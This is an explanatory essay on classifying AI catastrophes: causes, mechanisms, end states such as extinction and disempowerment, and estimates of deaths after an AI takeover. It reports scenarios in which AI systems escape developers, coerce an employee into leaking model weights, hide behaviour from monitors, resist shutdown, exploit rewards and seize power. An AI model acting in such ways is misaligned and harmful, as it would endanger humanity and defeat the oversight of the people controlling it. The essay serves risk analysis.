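# Mechanisms of harm, end states and severity in the classification of AI catastrophes

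## Four questions about a catastrophe: why it starts, how it harms, how it ends, how bad it is

An AI catastrophe is a society-scale disaster that artificial intelligence plays a substantial part in causing. People might use an AI system to build a weapon, or governments might hand so many decisions to automated systems that nobody can take them back, so the harm need not involve a machine that acts on its own. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

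Researchers, companies and governments have drawn up many lists of these disasters. Typical entries are engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and human extinction. The entries answer different questions. An engineered pandemic is a way of doing harm, whereas extinction is an end state that a pandemic or something else could cause.

A full account of a catastrophe answers four questions. The *initiating cause* is why the harmful process started, which may be misaligned goals (an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend), malicious use, an accident, or competitive pressure to deploy a system too early. The *mechanism of harm* is how the process did its damage, for example through a pandemic, a seizure of power or a gradual handover of decisions. The *end state* is the condition humanity is in at some stated later date. *Severity*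 is how bad that condition is. It can be measured by deaths, permanence or lost future value, and different measures can rank the same two outcomes differently.

Safety engineers use a similar vocabulary. Chin borrows three terms from risk-management standards: a hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is an occurrence or change in circumstances, and a consequence is an outcome of the event that affects someone's objectives. An event corresponds roughly to the mechanism, and a consequence covers both end state and severity. But a hazard differs from an initiating cause. Chin counts a model's ability to help with biological weapons as a hazard even if nobody misuses it, since the same ability also serves medical research.

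### An engineered pandemic

Suppose a pathogen designed with the help of an AI system begins to spread in several cities at once. Developers take this possibility seriously. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

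The pandemic could have any of the four causes. A terrorist group seeking mass death might have used the AI system as an assistant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this as harm without misalignment, because the system correctly follows harmful instructions. An AI system with misaligned goals might have arranged the release itself. Or a laboratory might have made the pathogen by mistake. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* describes Australian researchers who were trying to design a contraceptive virus for pest control and instead produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Competitive pressure tends to work through the other causes, as when a company in a race releases a biological design tool before it has finished testing who can abuse it.

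In all these cases, the mechanism is a pathogen that infects people faster than health services can contain it. Two of Chin's own scenarios include this mechanism. In the scenario for human misuse of biological weapons, someone releases an agent that causes mass injury and loss of life. In the scenario for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and builds drones, and humans go extinct. An epidemiologist who knew only that an engineered pathogen was spreading could not tell which scenario was unfolding.

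### Where the pandemic could leave humanity

Sienicki and Sienicki define three permanent end states, and they define them strictly.

*Human extinction* means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A pandemic that killed billions but left survivors would not be extinction, even if the survivors were unable to reproduce, until the last of them died. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. His team still judged extinction by pandemic plausible. They thought that a combination of pathogens could probably approach total lethality, but that an AI system would also have to reach the communities that sealed themselves off.

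*Irreversible collapse* means that humans may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization. The 800,000 might be too scattered to preserve any technical knowledge, and their descendants might never regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki do not require recovery to be quick or to restore today's institutions, so a collapse that lasts for centuries is still recoverable if the means of rebuilding exist. A failure to rebuild by a given date does not show that a collapse is irreversible. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why rebuilding is no longer possible.

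*Permanent disempowerment* means that humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its long-term course, with no realistic way of regaining it. People might remain numerous and well off. In the pandemic case, governments might hand quarantine, food distribution and policing to automated systems during the emergency, save most of the population, and find afterwards that no institution can revoke the arrangement. The handover would count as permanent disempowerment only if people lost the power to reverse it for good.

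*Recovery* covers the remaining cases, in which serious harm occurs but population, civilization and human influence all survive or return. A society that rebuilt its cities and hospitals under a permanent loss of control would not have recovered, however healthy its people were. The pandemic would belong here if its 800,000 survivors did rebuild, even though it had killed almost everyone.

### Three features and no single scale

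Sienicki and Sienicki describe the state of the world by three features: biological survival, civilizational capacity and human agency (people's practical ability to set objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI). The table applies these features to four versions of the pandemic. The death tolls are illustrative and assume a world population of about eight billion.

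| End state | Biological survival | Civilizational capacity | Human agency | Deaths | Permanent loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Nobody alive | None | None | Everyone | Yes |
| Irreversible collapse | 800,000 survivors | Too low to rebuild, for good | Survivors run their own small communities | 99.99% | Yes |
| Permanent disempowerment | Most people alive | Intact | Gone for good | 1% | Yes |
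| Recovery | 800,000 survivors | Falls, then returns | Kept or restored | 99.99% | No, apart from the deaths |

Sienicki and Sienicki decline to combine the three features into one damage score. As the table shows, deaths alone do not distinguish the collapse from the recovery, and they make the disempowerment look mild. The features also have no common unit. Survival is the number of people alive, capacity is a bundle of functions such as industry and communication, and agency has a scale from 0 to 1 that shows only which direction is worse.

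The end states also need not occur in the order a single scale would suggest, from disempowerment to collapse to extinction. A sufficiently lethal pathogen could cause extinction without a separate stage of collapse, and humanity could gradually lose its influence without any disaster.

Even together, the three features describe only a single moment. Two groups of survivors might look identical ten years after the pandemic, with the same population and the same ruined industry, while only one still has the knowledge and coordination to rebuild. Whether a catastrophe is permanent depends on which futures are still possible, so establishing permanence takes evidence beyond a description of the present.

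### Existential catastrophe

Much of the literature uses the broader term "existential risk", which covers all three permanent end states. Bostrom, a philosopher writing in 2002, sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, while a terminal harm kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. He called a risk existential if it was both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Even a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade counts as endurable in his scheme, because humanity could eventually recover.

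Toby Ord, also a philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides these catastrophes by the future in which humanity becomes stuck: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a world whose civilization survives in a terrible form with little or no value. This last category, unrecoverable dystopia, only partly overlaps with permanent disempowerment, because a dystopia could have human rulers and a powerless humanity could live in comfort. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that calling comfortable powerlessness an existential catastrophe requires a value judgment about which kinds of influence matter, and whose.

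"Extinction" describes an end state, whereas calling something an "existential catastrophe" also involves a judgment about how much was lost. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a case close to the running example, in which a pandemic leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level and advanced technological civilization never re-emerges. Humanity survives but loses nearly everything its future might have held. Greaves also finds a definition by extinction too broad in one respect, because humanity must die out eventually, if only at the heat death of the universe, so only *premature* extinction can be the catastrophe. Even the premature extinction of *Homo sapiens* might not be a disaster if descendants or other successors carried on a flourishing civilization.

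Greaves and the Sienickis disagree about permanence. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that has taken over the world and will very probably last until humans die out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. She counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe immediately, because it sharply lowers the expected value of the future. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the outcome from its probability, so in their view a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a loss irreversible. If someone did overthrow the regime, Greaves would say that a catastrophe and then an equally large stroke of good fortune had occurred, while under the Sienickis' definitions the permanent end state would never have occurred. The Sienickis' reading suits a classification by end state better because forecasters can assign a probability to a definite outcome, whereas Greaves's definition already includes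 a probability.

### Joint and conditional probability

Two kinds of probability connect a mechanism to an end state. A *joint probability* is the chance that two things both happen, such as an engineered pandemic and human extinction. A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another has happened, such as extinction once the pandemic has begun. The joint probability equals the chance of the pandemic multiplied by the chance of extinction given the pandemic.

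In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely futures, each with exactly one end state, an engineered pandemic threatens civilization in 100. Humanity recovers in 95 of those. Of the other five, one ends in extinction, two in irreversible collapse and two in permanent disempowerment. The probability of the pandemic is therefore 10%, the probability of extinction given the pandemic is 1%, and the joint probability of pandemic and extinction is 0.1%. For the three permanent end states together, the conditional probability is 5% and the joint probability is 0.5%.

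The 900 futures without a pandemic matter too. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total as

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C),

where C is a specified catastrophe and E is any of the three permanent end states. Analysts may drop the last term only if they are willing to assume that it is zero, and gradual disempowerment is a reason not to. Suppose that 15 of the 900 futures end in permanent loss by some other route. The total is then 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.015, or 2%. One can also run the question backwards: of the 20 futures that end in permanent loss, five contain the pandemic, so the chance of the pandemic given permanent loss is 25%.

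The conditional and joint probabilities can move in opposite directions. Suppose that better disease surveillance prevents 60 of the 100 pandemics, and that one of those 60 would have ended in permanent loss. Forty pandemics remain, four of them with a permanent end state. The conditional probability has doubled from 5% to 10%, although the world is safer and the joint probability has dropped from 0.5% to 0.4%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect. When a safeguard stops mostly recoverable disasters, a larger share of the remaining ones is permanent, and a forecaster who watches only the conditional probability will think that the safeguard failed.

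### Mixed lists

Many classifications confuse the four questions by treating the answer to one as if it settled another. An example is "The risks are bioweapons, takeover and extinction." Bioweapons and *AI takeover*, in which AI systems that do not serve human intentions seize effectively all power, are mechanisms of harm, while extinction is an end state. A list that includes both mechanisms and end states is a *mixed list*.

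The list does not sort futures cleanly. A future in which an AI system seizes power by releasing a pathogen that kills everyone belongs under all three headings. A pandemic from which humanity recovers goes under "bioweapons", at the same level as extinction. A slow handover of decisions that ends in permanent disempowerment fits under none of the headings.

According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that set the risk of extinction from AI alongside other risks "such as pandemics". The statement works well enough as an appeal for attention, but an AI-assisted pandemic could count as both an AI risk and a pandemic risk. The popular word "doom" is imprecise about the end state. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it for literal extinction,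 and others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

The four questions are separate, but their answers can depend on each other. Vermeer's team concluded that none of the extinction scenarios they examined could happen by accident, because an AI system would need, among other things, the objective of causing extinction and the ability to keep going after society had started to collapse. If they are right, learning that the pathogen escaped from a laboratory by mistake should lower estimates of the chance that the pandemic causes extinction. It should affect estimates of irreversible collapse much less, because collapse does not require killing the last survivors.

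## One mechanism can end in extinction, disempowerment or recovery

A laboratory accident and a deliberate attack can release the same pathogen and still leave humanity in different conditions. The outcome depends partly on how early doctors notice the outbreak, whether governments contain it or lose track of it, and whether some communities escape it if it spreads worldwide.

### Origin, scaling and endgame

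*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages. At the *origin*, something begins to cause damage. During *scaling*, the damage grows into a global catastrophe, one that might threaten the future of civilization. In the *endgame*, the catastrophe kills everyone still alive or leaves the survivors unable to last. Each stage has its own defence. Prevention keeps the catastrophe from starting, response stops it before it becomes global, and resilience lets some people live through it and rebuild.

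Their example is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus, causing a pandemic that eventually kills everyone. The risk is classified separately by its origin, scaling and endgame. By origin it is a *malicious* risk, because a small group intends the harm. If the virus had escaped from an experiment despite safety precautions, it would be an *accident* risk. By scaling it is a *cascading* risk, because the damage grows in many moderate steps as people infect one another. An asteroid strike, by contrast, is global from the start, and a nuclear war scales through *leverage*, since a few people can set off enormous damage through a chain of command. In the endgame the virus is a *vector* risk, because people carry it to wherever other people are.

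A vector would struggle to cause extinction directly because it would have to reach disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore have another endgame class, *agency* risk, in which someone deliberately tries to reach everybody and can adapt to the survivors' plans. An undirected virus may never reach the sealed-off communities that worried Vermeer's team at RAND, whereas an AI system trying to kill everyone could search for them.

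Nuclear war can also end in several ways. In one of the paper's scenarios, a faulty early-warning system leads a country to launch its missiles, and the resulting nuclear winter makes Earth unable to support human life. In another, a conventional war escalates to nuclear weapons and some people survive, but civilization never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills the survivors. Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, thinks that even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive and could eventually restore the species.

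The three stages give a formula for the probability p that a particular risk causes extinction within some period:

p = c × g × e.

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. The factor g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global once it has started, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

The formula can be applied to the previous section's 1,000 hypothetical futures, in which a pandemic threatened civilization in 100 and killed everyone in one of those 100. Suppose also that an engineered pathogen starts a serious outbreak in 400 futures, and that health services contain 300 of these outbreaks before they become global. Then c is 40%, g is 25%, e is 1%, and p is 0.1%. Halving any of the three factors halves p, but cutting c by ten percentage points lowers p to 0.075%, while cutting g by ten points lowers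 it to 0.06%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which factor they can halve most often. Each defence gets harder to improve as more money is spent on it, so a large budget should usually be split among all three.

The formula treats the defences as separate, although they can interfere with each other. For example, travel restrictions that slow a pandemic can also slow research on a treatment. The formula also covers only extinction, so the remaining 1 − e includes every other outcome of a global catastrophe, whether the survivors rebuild, scatter permanently or live under a power they cannot remove.

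The paper also classifies a scenario in which an AI agent unexpectedly improves itself very quickly and kills all humans so that they cannot interfere with its goals. The risk is *unseen* in origin because nobody knew the method could produce such an agent. It scales by leverage, and its endgame is an agency risk. The scenario includes the decision to kill everyone, but an AI system could take all power without deciding to do that.

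### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguishes loss of control from the deaths that could follow. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and says most people "could die" if that happened.

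Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates the second step in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guesses. They are useful because he states each part separately, which lets a reader change one and see how the total changes.

Greenblatt's whole estimate is conditional on AI takeover, and it leaves out cases in which AI systems gain power through deals with humans that they then honour. In the formula above, this means prevention and response have already failed, and his probability of extinction corresponds to e.

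Unlike the strictly biological definition of extinction, his counts a person as dead if an AI system changes them, without their informed consent, into someone extremely different, and as alive if they agreed to have their mind copied into a computer. If everyone willingly became a digital mind and no biological humans remained, humanity would therefore be extinct by the Sienickis' definition but not by Greenblatt's. The reverse would hold if an AI system forcibly rewrote everyone's preferences but left their bodies alive. Greenblatt also requires that the takeover cause the extinction within 300 years.

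People could die in three ways.

AI systems with all the power would probably expand industry very quickly, building factories, energy plants and computers. That growth might boil the oceans, use up the biosphere for energy and material, or take Earth apart. Unless the AI systems had some motive to keep people alive, this expansion would kill everyone as a by-product.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He puts the chance that a small motive is not enough at 20%, so the chance that the motive exists and suffices is 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motive is large, which lowers the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to roughly 72%. Some AI systems might not want rapid expansion at all, which raises the figure a little more. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills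 a large share of humanity. He assigns 15 of those 25 percentage points to extinction but does not derive that number.

He puts the expected share of people killed by expansion at about 30%. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points, futures in which many but not all people die contribute 7, and futures in which a smaller share dies contribute about 7. These figures imply that around 70% of people die in the middle group of futures and about 9% in the last.

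A misaligned AI system might actively want to kill people. Humans are prominent in AI training data, so the system might develop strong preferences about humans in particular, and some of those preferences could be deadly. Greenblatt finds this unlikely because he thinks an AI system that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive. He gives this mechanism an 8% chance of causing mass death, including a 4% chance of extinction.

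The takeover itself could be deadly, because killing many people might make it easier or make the winners' hold on power more secure. Failed attempts could be deadly too. Greenblatt estimates that this mechanism kills about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of extinction. Both figures assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

| Way people die, given takeover | Chance of mass death | Chance of extinction | Expected share killed |
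|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| Active wish to kill | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| Takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | No figure | 5% | 25% |
| All three combined | No figure | About 25% | About 50% |

The figures in the extinction column come close to Greenblatt's total of about 25%. Out of 100 takeovers, expansion causes extinction in 15. The takeover itself causes it in 5% of the other 85, or about four, and active wishes to kill cause it in another four, which makes 23.

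The two figures in the last column can't be added because they count some of the same deaths. Their sum is 55%, which is more than the total. Greenblatt instead estimates that about 35% of people die in the 75% of takeovers without extinction. Those deaths contribute roughly 25 points to the total, and the extinctions contribute the other 25.

He does not show where the 35% comes from, but his other numbers give roughly the same figure. If extinction does not occur, expansion kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover itself kills about 21%. If the two are treated as independent, together they kill 34%, and the active wishes add a percentage point or two.

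Greenblatt's estimate implies that an AI takeover has a one in four chance of leading to human extinction. Otherwise, about two-thirds of the people now alive survive on average, but AI systems hold all the power. This is permanent disempowerment unless the survivors someday regain their influence.

### How much the AI systems care, and at what price

The result depends mostly on whether AI systems would have some motive to keep humans alive. In this debate, "caring" means only that a system gives up some resources so that humans survive.

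Greenblatt is optimistic because an AI system would need very little motivation to keep people alive. Moving people into shelters during the expansion would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Since the AI systems could eventually reach a vast number of galaxies, a delay of that length would reduce their long-run resources by well under a billionth. Leaving Earth's environment intact would use more resources than the shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. So a barely motivated AI system might let the oceans boil and keep people in shelters, which would count as survival in the table.

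The motive could come from the system's own preferences or from trade. Aliens that the AI systems meet later might reward them for having kept humanity alive. Greenblatt also considers *acausal trade*, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate because each predicts what the other would do. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he attributed about 60% of the chance of slight caring to trade and 40% to the systems' own preferences. Any estimate of that chance is fragile if it depends so much on trade, because nobody knows whether any trading partners exist.

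A reader of Redwood Research's blog accepted the structure of the argument but rejected this input. The reader put the chance of a motive at no more than 10 to 15% overall, with about 1% for caring that comes from training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse, and 5 to 10% for trade with aliens. The reader thought that developers who had instilled real concern for humans would mostly have prevented the takeover. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15%, and leaving his other steps unchanged, lowers the chance that a motive exists and suffices from about 72% to about 13%. Industrial expansion would then kill a large share of humanity in more than four out of five takeovers.

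Others doubt that humans are likely to survive just because sparing them would take few of an AI's resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the solar energy it could otherwise collect. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, a request he says Arnault would refuse.

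A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that refusal might be the normal case. Even a billionth of everything reachable could be an entire galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI system that slightly preferred a world with humans in it might likewise always find a better use for the resources.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent gives up a small fraction of its resources, however rich it is. People often behave like this. Even those who judge actions mainly by their total benefit would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Neither side has evidence about which kind of preference an advanced AI system would have. Studying today's systems cannot settle the question, because none has had to choose between sparing humanity and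 gaining vast resources.

Greenblatt became more pessimistic in a later comment, raising his estimate of the chance that rapid industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and of something that is effectively extinction to about 25%. If the second figure also refers to expansion alone, as the wording suggests, his implied chance of extinction given takeover rises from about 25% to a little over 30%.

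### Secure power and competition

An AI system that could defeat humanity easily has less reason to kill people than one that might lose. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the systems that take over are relatively weak, because they would be less sure of winning while billions of potential opponents were alive. A system that won without gaining total dominance might also exterminate people afterwards as a precaution.

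Christiano makes a similar point in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A very powerful AI system could protect itself from humans using a trivial share of its resources, while a weak one might have to carry out deadly threats to make people back down.

Greenblatt partly relies on a comparison with human coups, which usually kill a small fraction of the population and often succeed best with little bloodshed. An AI system might also spare people to keep human allies for a while, or gain control gradually, in which case violence might only provoke resistance. Commenters objected that coup leaders need people to rule and want foreign governments to keep trading with them. An AI system with enough robots would need neither subjects nor trading partners. This objection weakens the comparison but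 doesn't affect the point about gradual control.

Competition among AI systems could kill people even if each system would prefer to spare them. If two systems racing to expand both paused for a month, they would lose almost nothing in the long run, because nearly all the galaxies would still be within reach. But if only one paused, the other might get most of the resources. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, ahead of simple indifference. Greenblatt includes it among the reasons a small motive to spare people might not be enough. He adds that having many rogue systems in different situations makes it more likely that at least one would gain from mass death, for example through a pandemic.

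Referring to "the AI" in the singular can be misleading. If several systems could make a binding agreement, they might all keep humans alive, with each giving up almost nothing. But as another commenter on Soares's essay pointed out, they could just as easily agree to divide the universe among themselves and leave humans out.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Greenblatt estimates that AI takeovers without extinction would kill 35% of humanity on average, but some forecasters who share much of his approach consider death tolls near that average unlikely. They expect a takeover to kill either a small part of humanity or almost all of it.

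One of their reasons is that people would fight back if factories were making the planet uninhabitable. Either the resistance would succeed before the AI system had a decisive advantage, or the system would have a motive to eliminate its opponents. For billions to die and billions to survive, the system would have to care enough about people to disarm them without violence, but not enough to avoid killing them by accident later.

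Another reason is that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals, power grids and armies hold deaths down while they function, but deaths can rise steeply once they are overwhelmed. Finally, an AI system strong enough to kill half of humanity might soon have far more power than it needs to kill everyone, so only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would produce an intermediate death toll. Aircraft accidents follow a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

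The argument about resistance is strongest before a takeover is complete. Once AI systems hold effectively all power, as Greenblatt assumes, the survivors are no longer a threat, and their number depends on how much effort the systems put into sheltering them. Intermediate death tolls could also come from the struggle for power. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of all people, and an AI system might win power through such a war and then stop killing.

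Still, the argument casts doubt on one part of his table, the ten percentage points for industrial expansion that kills a large share of people but not everyone. If all ten points were moved to extinction, the chance of extinction given takeover would be about 33%. Expected deaths would rise less, because about 70% of people already die in those futures.

### The view that takeover kills everyone

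Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In their illustrative story, two of the causes of death Greenblatt describes occur in sequence. A superhuman AI system called Sable escapes from its developer, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It later becomes a true superintelligence, invents microscopic self-replicating factories and covers Earth with power plants.

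Soares gives two reasons why an AI system with no concern for humans would kill them. First, the system could use the energy in the biosphere, and people would freeze if it enclosed or dismantled the Sun. Second, humans who had built one superintelligence could build a rival, and Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them forever. One commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

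Both of Soares's reasons assume complete indifference, which Greenblatt agrees would be fatal. Soares and Greenblatt disagree about partial concern. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system could care about people in many ways, very few of which would go well. A system that reserved a billionth of the universe for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the destruction of humanity. It might edit people into a form it liked better, much as conservationists might remove the cruellest parasites from nature if they could. It might hold society to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions, because they doubt that the system would set anything aside for humans.

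Most of these examples, however, end in permanent disempowerment, possibly of a terrible kind, rather than extinction, because the people whom an AI system edits, governs or confines are still alive. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that humanity would lose its future than to the claim that everyone would die.

Soares comes close to accepting this. In a reply to Christiano, he said he was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo. He also said he would count an AI system's improved copy of humanity as humanity's death. So some of the gap between 25% and near certainty is a disagreement about what extinction means. Greenblatt accepts that a takeover without extinction would still disempower people and probably make the future much worse. He thinks the difference between the estimates rarely changes what anyone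 should do.

The rest of the gap is a disagreement about AI motives. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Unlike Greenblatt's 25%, that figure is not conditional on takeover. But if AI can cause extinction only through takeover, the chance of extinction given takeover must be at least as high as the overall chance, so MIRI's figure implies that it is also above 90%. Someone who holds that view has to reject Greenblatt's 85% or believe that small motives almost never suffice.

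### Failed takeovers and contained outbreaks

A completed takeover leaves little room for recovery, because the people who would have to restore human influence have no power left. An *attempted* seizure of power uses the same mechanism but leaves much more room. If, for illustration, one attempt in five succeeded, then with Greenblatt's figures 100 attempts would produce five extinctions and 15 cases in which survivors live under AI control. The other 80 would fail, and humanity could recover after most of them.

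Kraus gives several reasons why a misaligned AI system might fail even if it were more intelligent than any human. Better security at AI companies could stop it from stealing a copy of itself, and better security at biological laboratories could stop it from starting a pandemic. Cheaper AI models could check its messages and memory for signs of a plot. Inventing self-replicating factories might take a moderately superhuman system a long time. Billions of other capable AI agents might also exist by then, and some might side with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the last point that people would not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

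A failed takeover attempt could still be a catastrophe. The system might release a pathogen to weaken its opponents and then lose, leaving millions dead and governments intact. Greenblatt's 25% and 50% estimates are conditional on a successful takeover, so they count deaths from failed attempts only if a later one succeeds.

Contained outbreaks are the same kind of case for pandemics. When they are included, 400 of the hypothetical futures involve an engineered pathogen, of which 395 end in recovery and one ends in extinction.

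Timing has a large effect on these numbers because epidemics grow exponentially. If an outbreak doubles every week, a response that starts ten weeks earlier faces an outbreak about a thousand times smaller. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend early detection, response plans that officials can carry out quickly, and preparations that the disaster itself cannot disable. They warn that a pathogen with a long incubation period can spread widely before anyone sees the danger. An intelligent adversary could deliberately choose such a pathogen, so the initiating cause can change the odds of recovery even when the mechanism is the same.

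A society recovering from one disaster can also be more exposed to the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that two global catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights there that planes had to taxi on the runway used for takeoff. Similarly, a failed takeover that killed millions could leave hospitals short of staff and governments distrustful of one another when the next pathogen appeared.

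## One end state can be reached by several mechanisms

Humanity could die out without a pandemic or an AI system seizing power. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which people starve because machines can put farmland to more profitable use. A government that had prepared only for pathogens and rogue AI systems would have no defence against such a famine.

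### Routes to the death of nearly everyone

Critch and Tsimerman, a computer scientist and a mathematician, use "omnicide" for an event that kills all or almost all humans. They sort these events by who meant to kill, which can be a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI system. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. An event that fits several categories goes into the earliest one in that order, so a massacre that an army and a company both intended counts under states. An omnicide is intentional even if the killers did not want everyone dead, as when a government attacks one enemy and almost all of humanity dies as a result.

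The starvation story is the unintentional case. In it, robots gain legal rights and, in some countries, public office. They then take over most jobs, until people are a small minority of consumers and voters. Solar panels that power machines earn more than crops, and pollution increases, harming people but not machines. Protesters have no economic or political power, and within a few years most of the remaining population starves.

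In the story about states, governments replace soldiers with huge drone fleets and program them to strike whenever an enemy crosses a set line. One violation triggers a response that crosses another line, and leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak at home. The machines keep fighting as people die. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and offers its private vaccine in exchange for safety, but the bargain fails.

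In the AI story, companies confine their most capable systems to special facilities, but a social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into handing over a copy of one. The two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots, and they win the global war that follows with the help of human allies. They keep the survivors comfortable and entertained until robots can run the economy alone, then harvest living things, including people, for fuel and building material.

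These categories describe initiating causes, and different causes can lead to the same mechanism. The unintentional story and the AI story both end with a machine economy consuming what people need to live, much like the industrial expansion in Greenblatt's estimate. In both, people also live for a time without any power. An observer would record disempowerment during that time, and extinction or something close to it a few years later.

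Critch and Tsimerman call their categories exhaustive, which is true for killings, but they knowingly leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. Their standard of "almost all" is also looser than extinction. The drone war and the company's pandemic both leave survivors, who might rebuild.

The stories don't include probabilities, but Critch had already given one for a similar route. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 post in which he saw an "additional 50% chance" that humanity would gradually cede control of Earth to AI and go extinct as a result. The causes of death he had in mind were pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict. This is one person's judgment, but anyone who even partly shares it cannot estimate extinction risk from sudden takeovers alone.

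### Routes to permanent disempowerment

Humanity could permanently lose its influence without anyone dying. AI systems could seize it in a sudden takeover, people could slowly hand it over to them, or a few people who command obedient AI could take it.

**A sudden AI takeover.** According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems could escape human control if three conditions were met. The systems would need abilities such as planning over long periods, hiding their behaviour from monitors and surviving attempts to shut them down. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people, perhaps because someone instructed them to or because their training gave them goals that nobody intended. Finally, people would have to deploy them where they could do serious damage, for example with access to power grids or permission to move money.

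The abilities are improving quickly. The report judged in February 2026 that AI agents could not yet work independently for as long as a loss of control would require, but noted that the time they could work on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers a threat model in which training on human feedback encourages AI systems to exploit flaws in their rewards, form misaligned goals and seek power to achieve them.

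Removing any of the three conditions would block this route. Developers can try to correct bad tendencies in training, watch a model's written reasoning for signs of them, and withhold access and permissions. Competition makes it difficult to withhold access and permissions, because a company that restricts its AI systems may lose business to one that does not.

**A slow loss of influence.** Kulveit and colleagues describe a route that requires neither hostile AI systems nor a sudden jump in their abilities. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without people. About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

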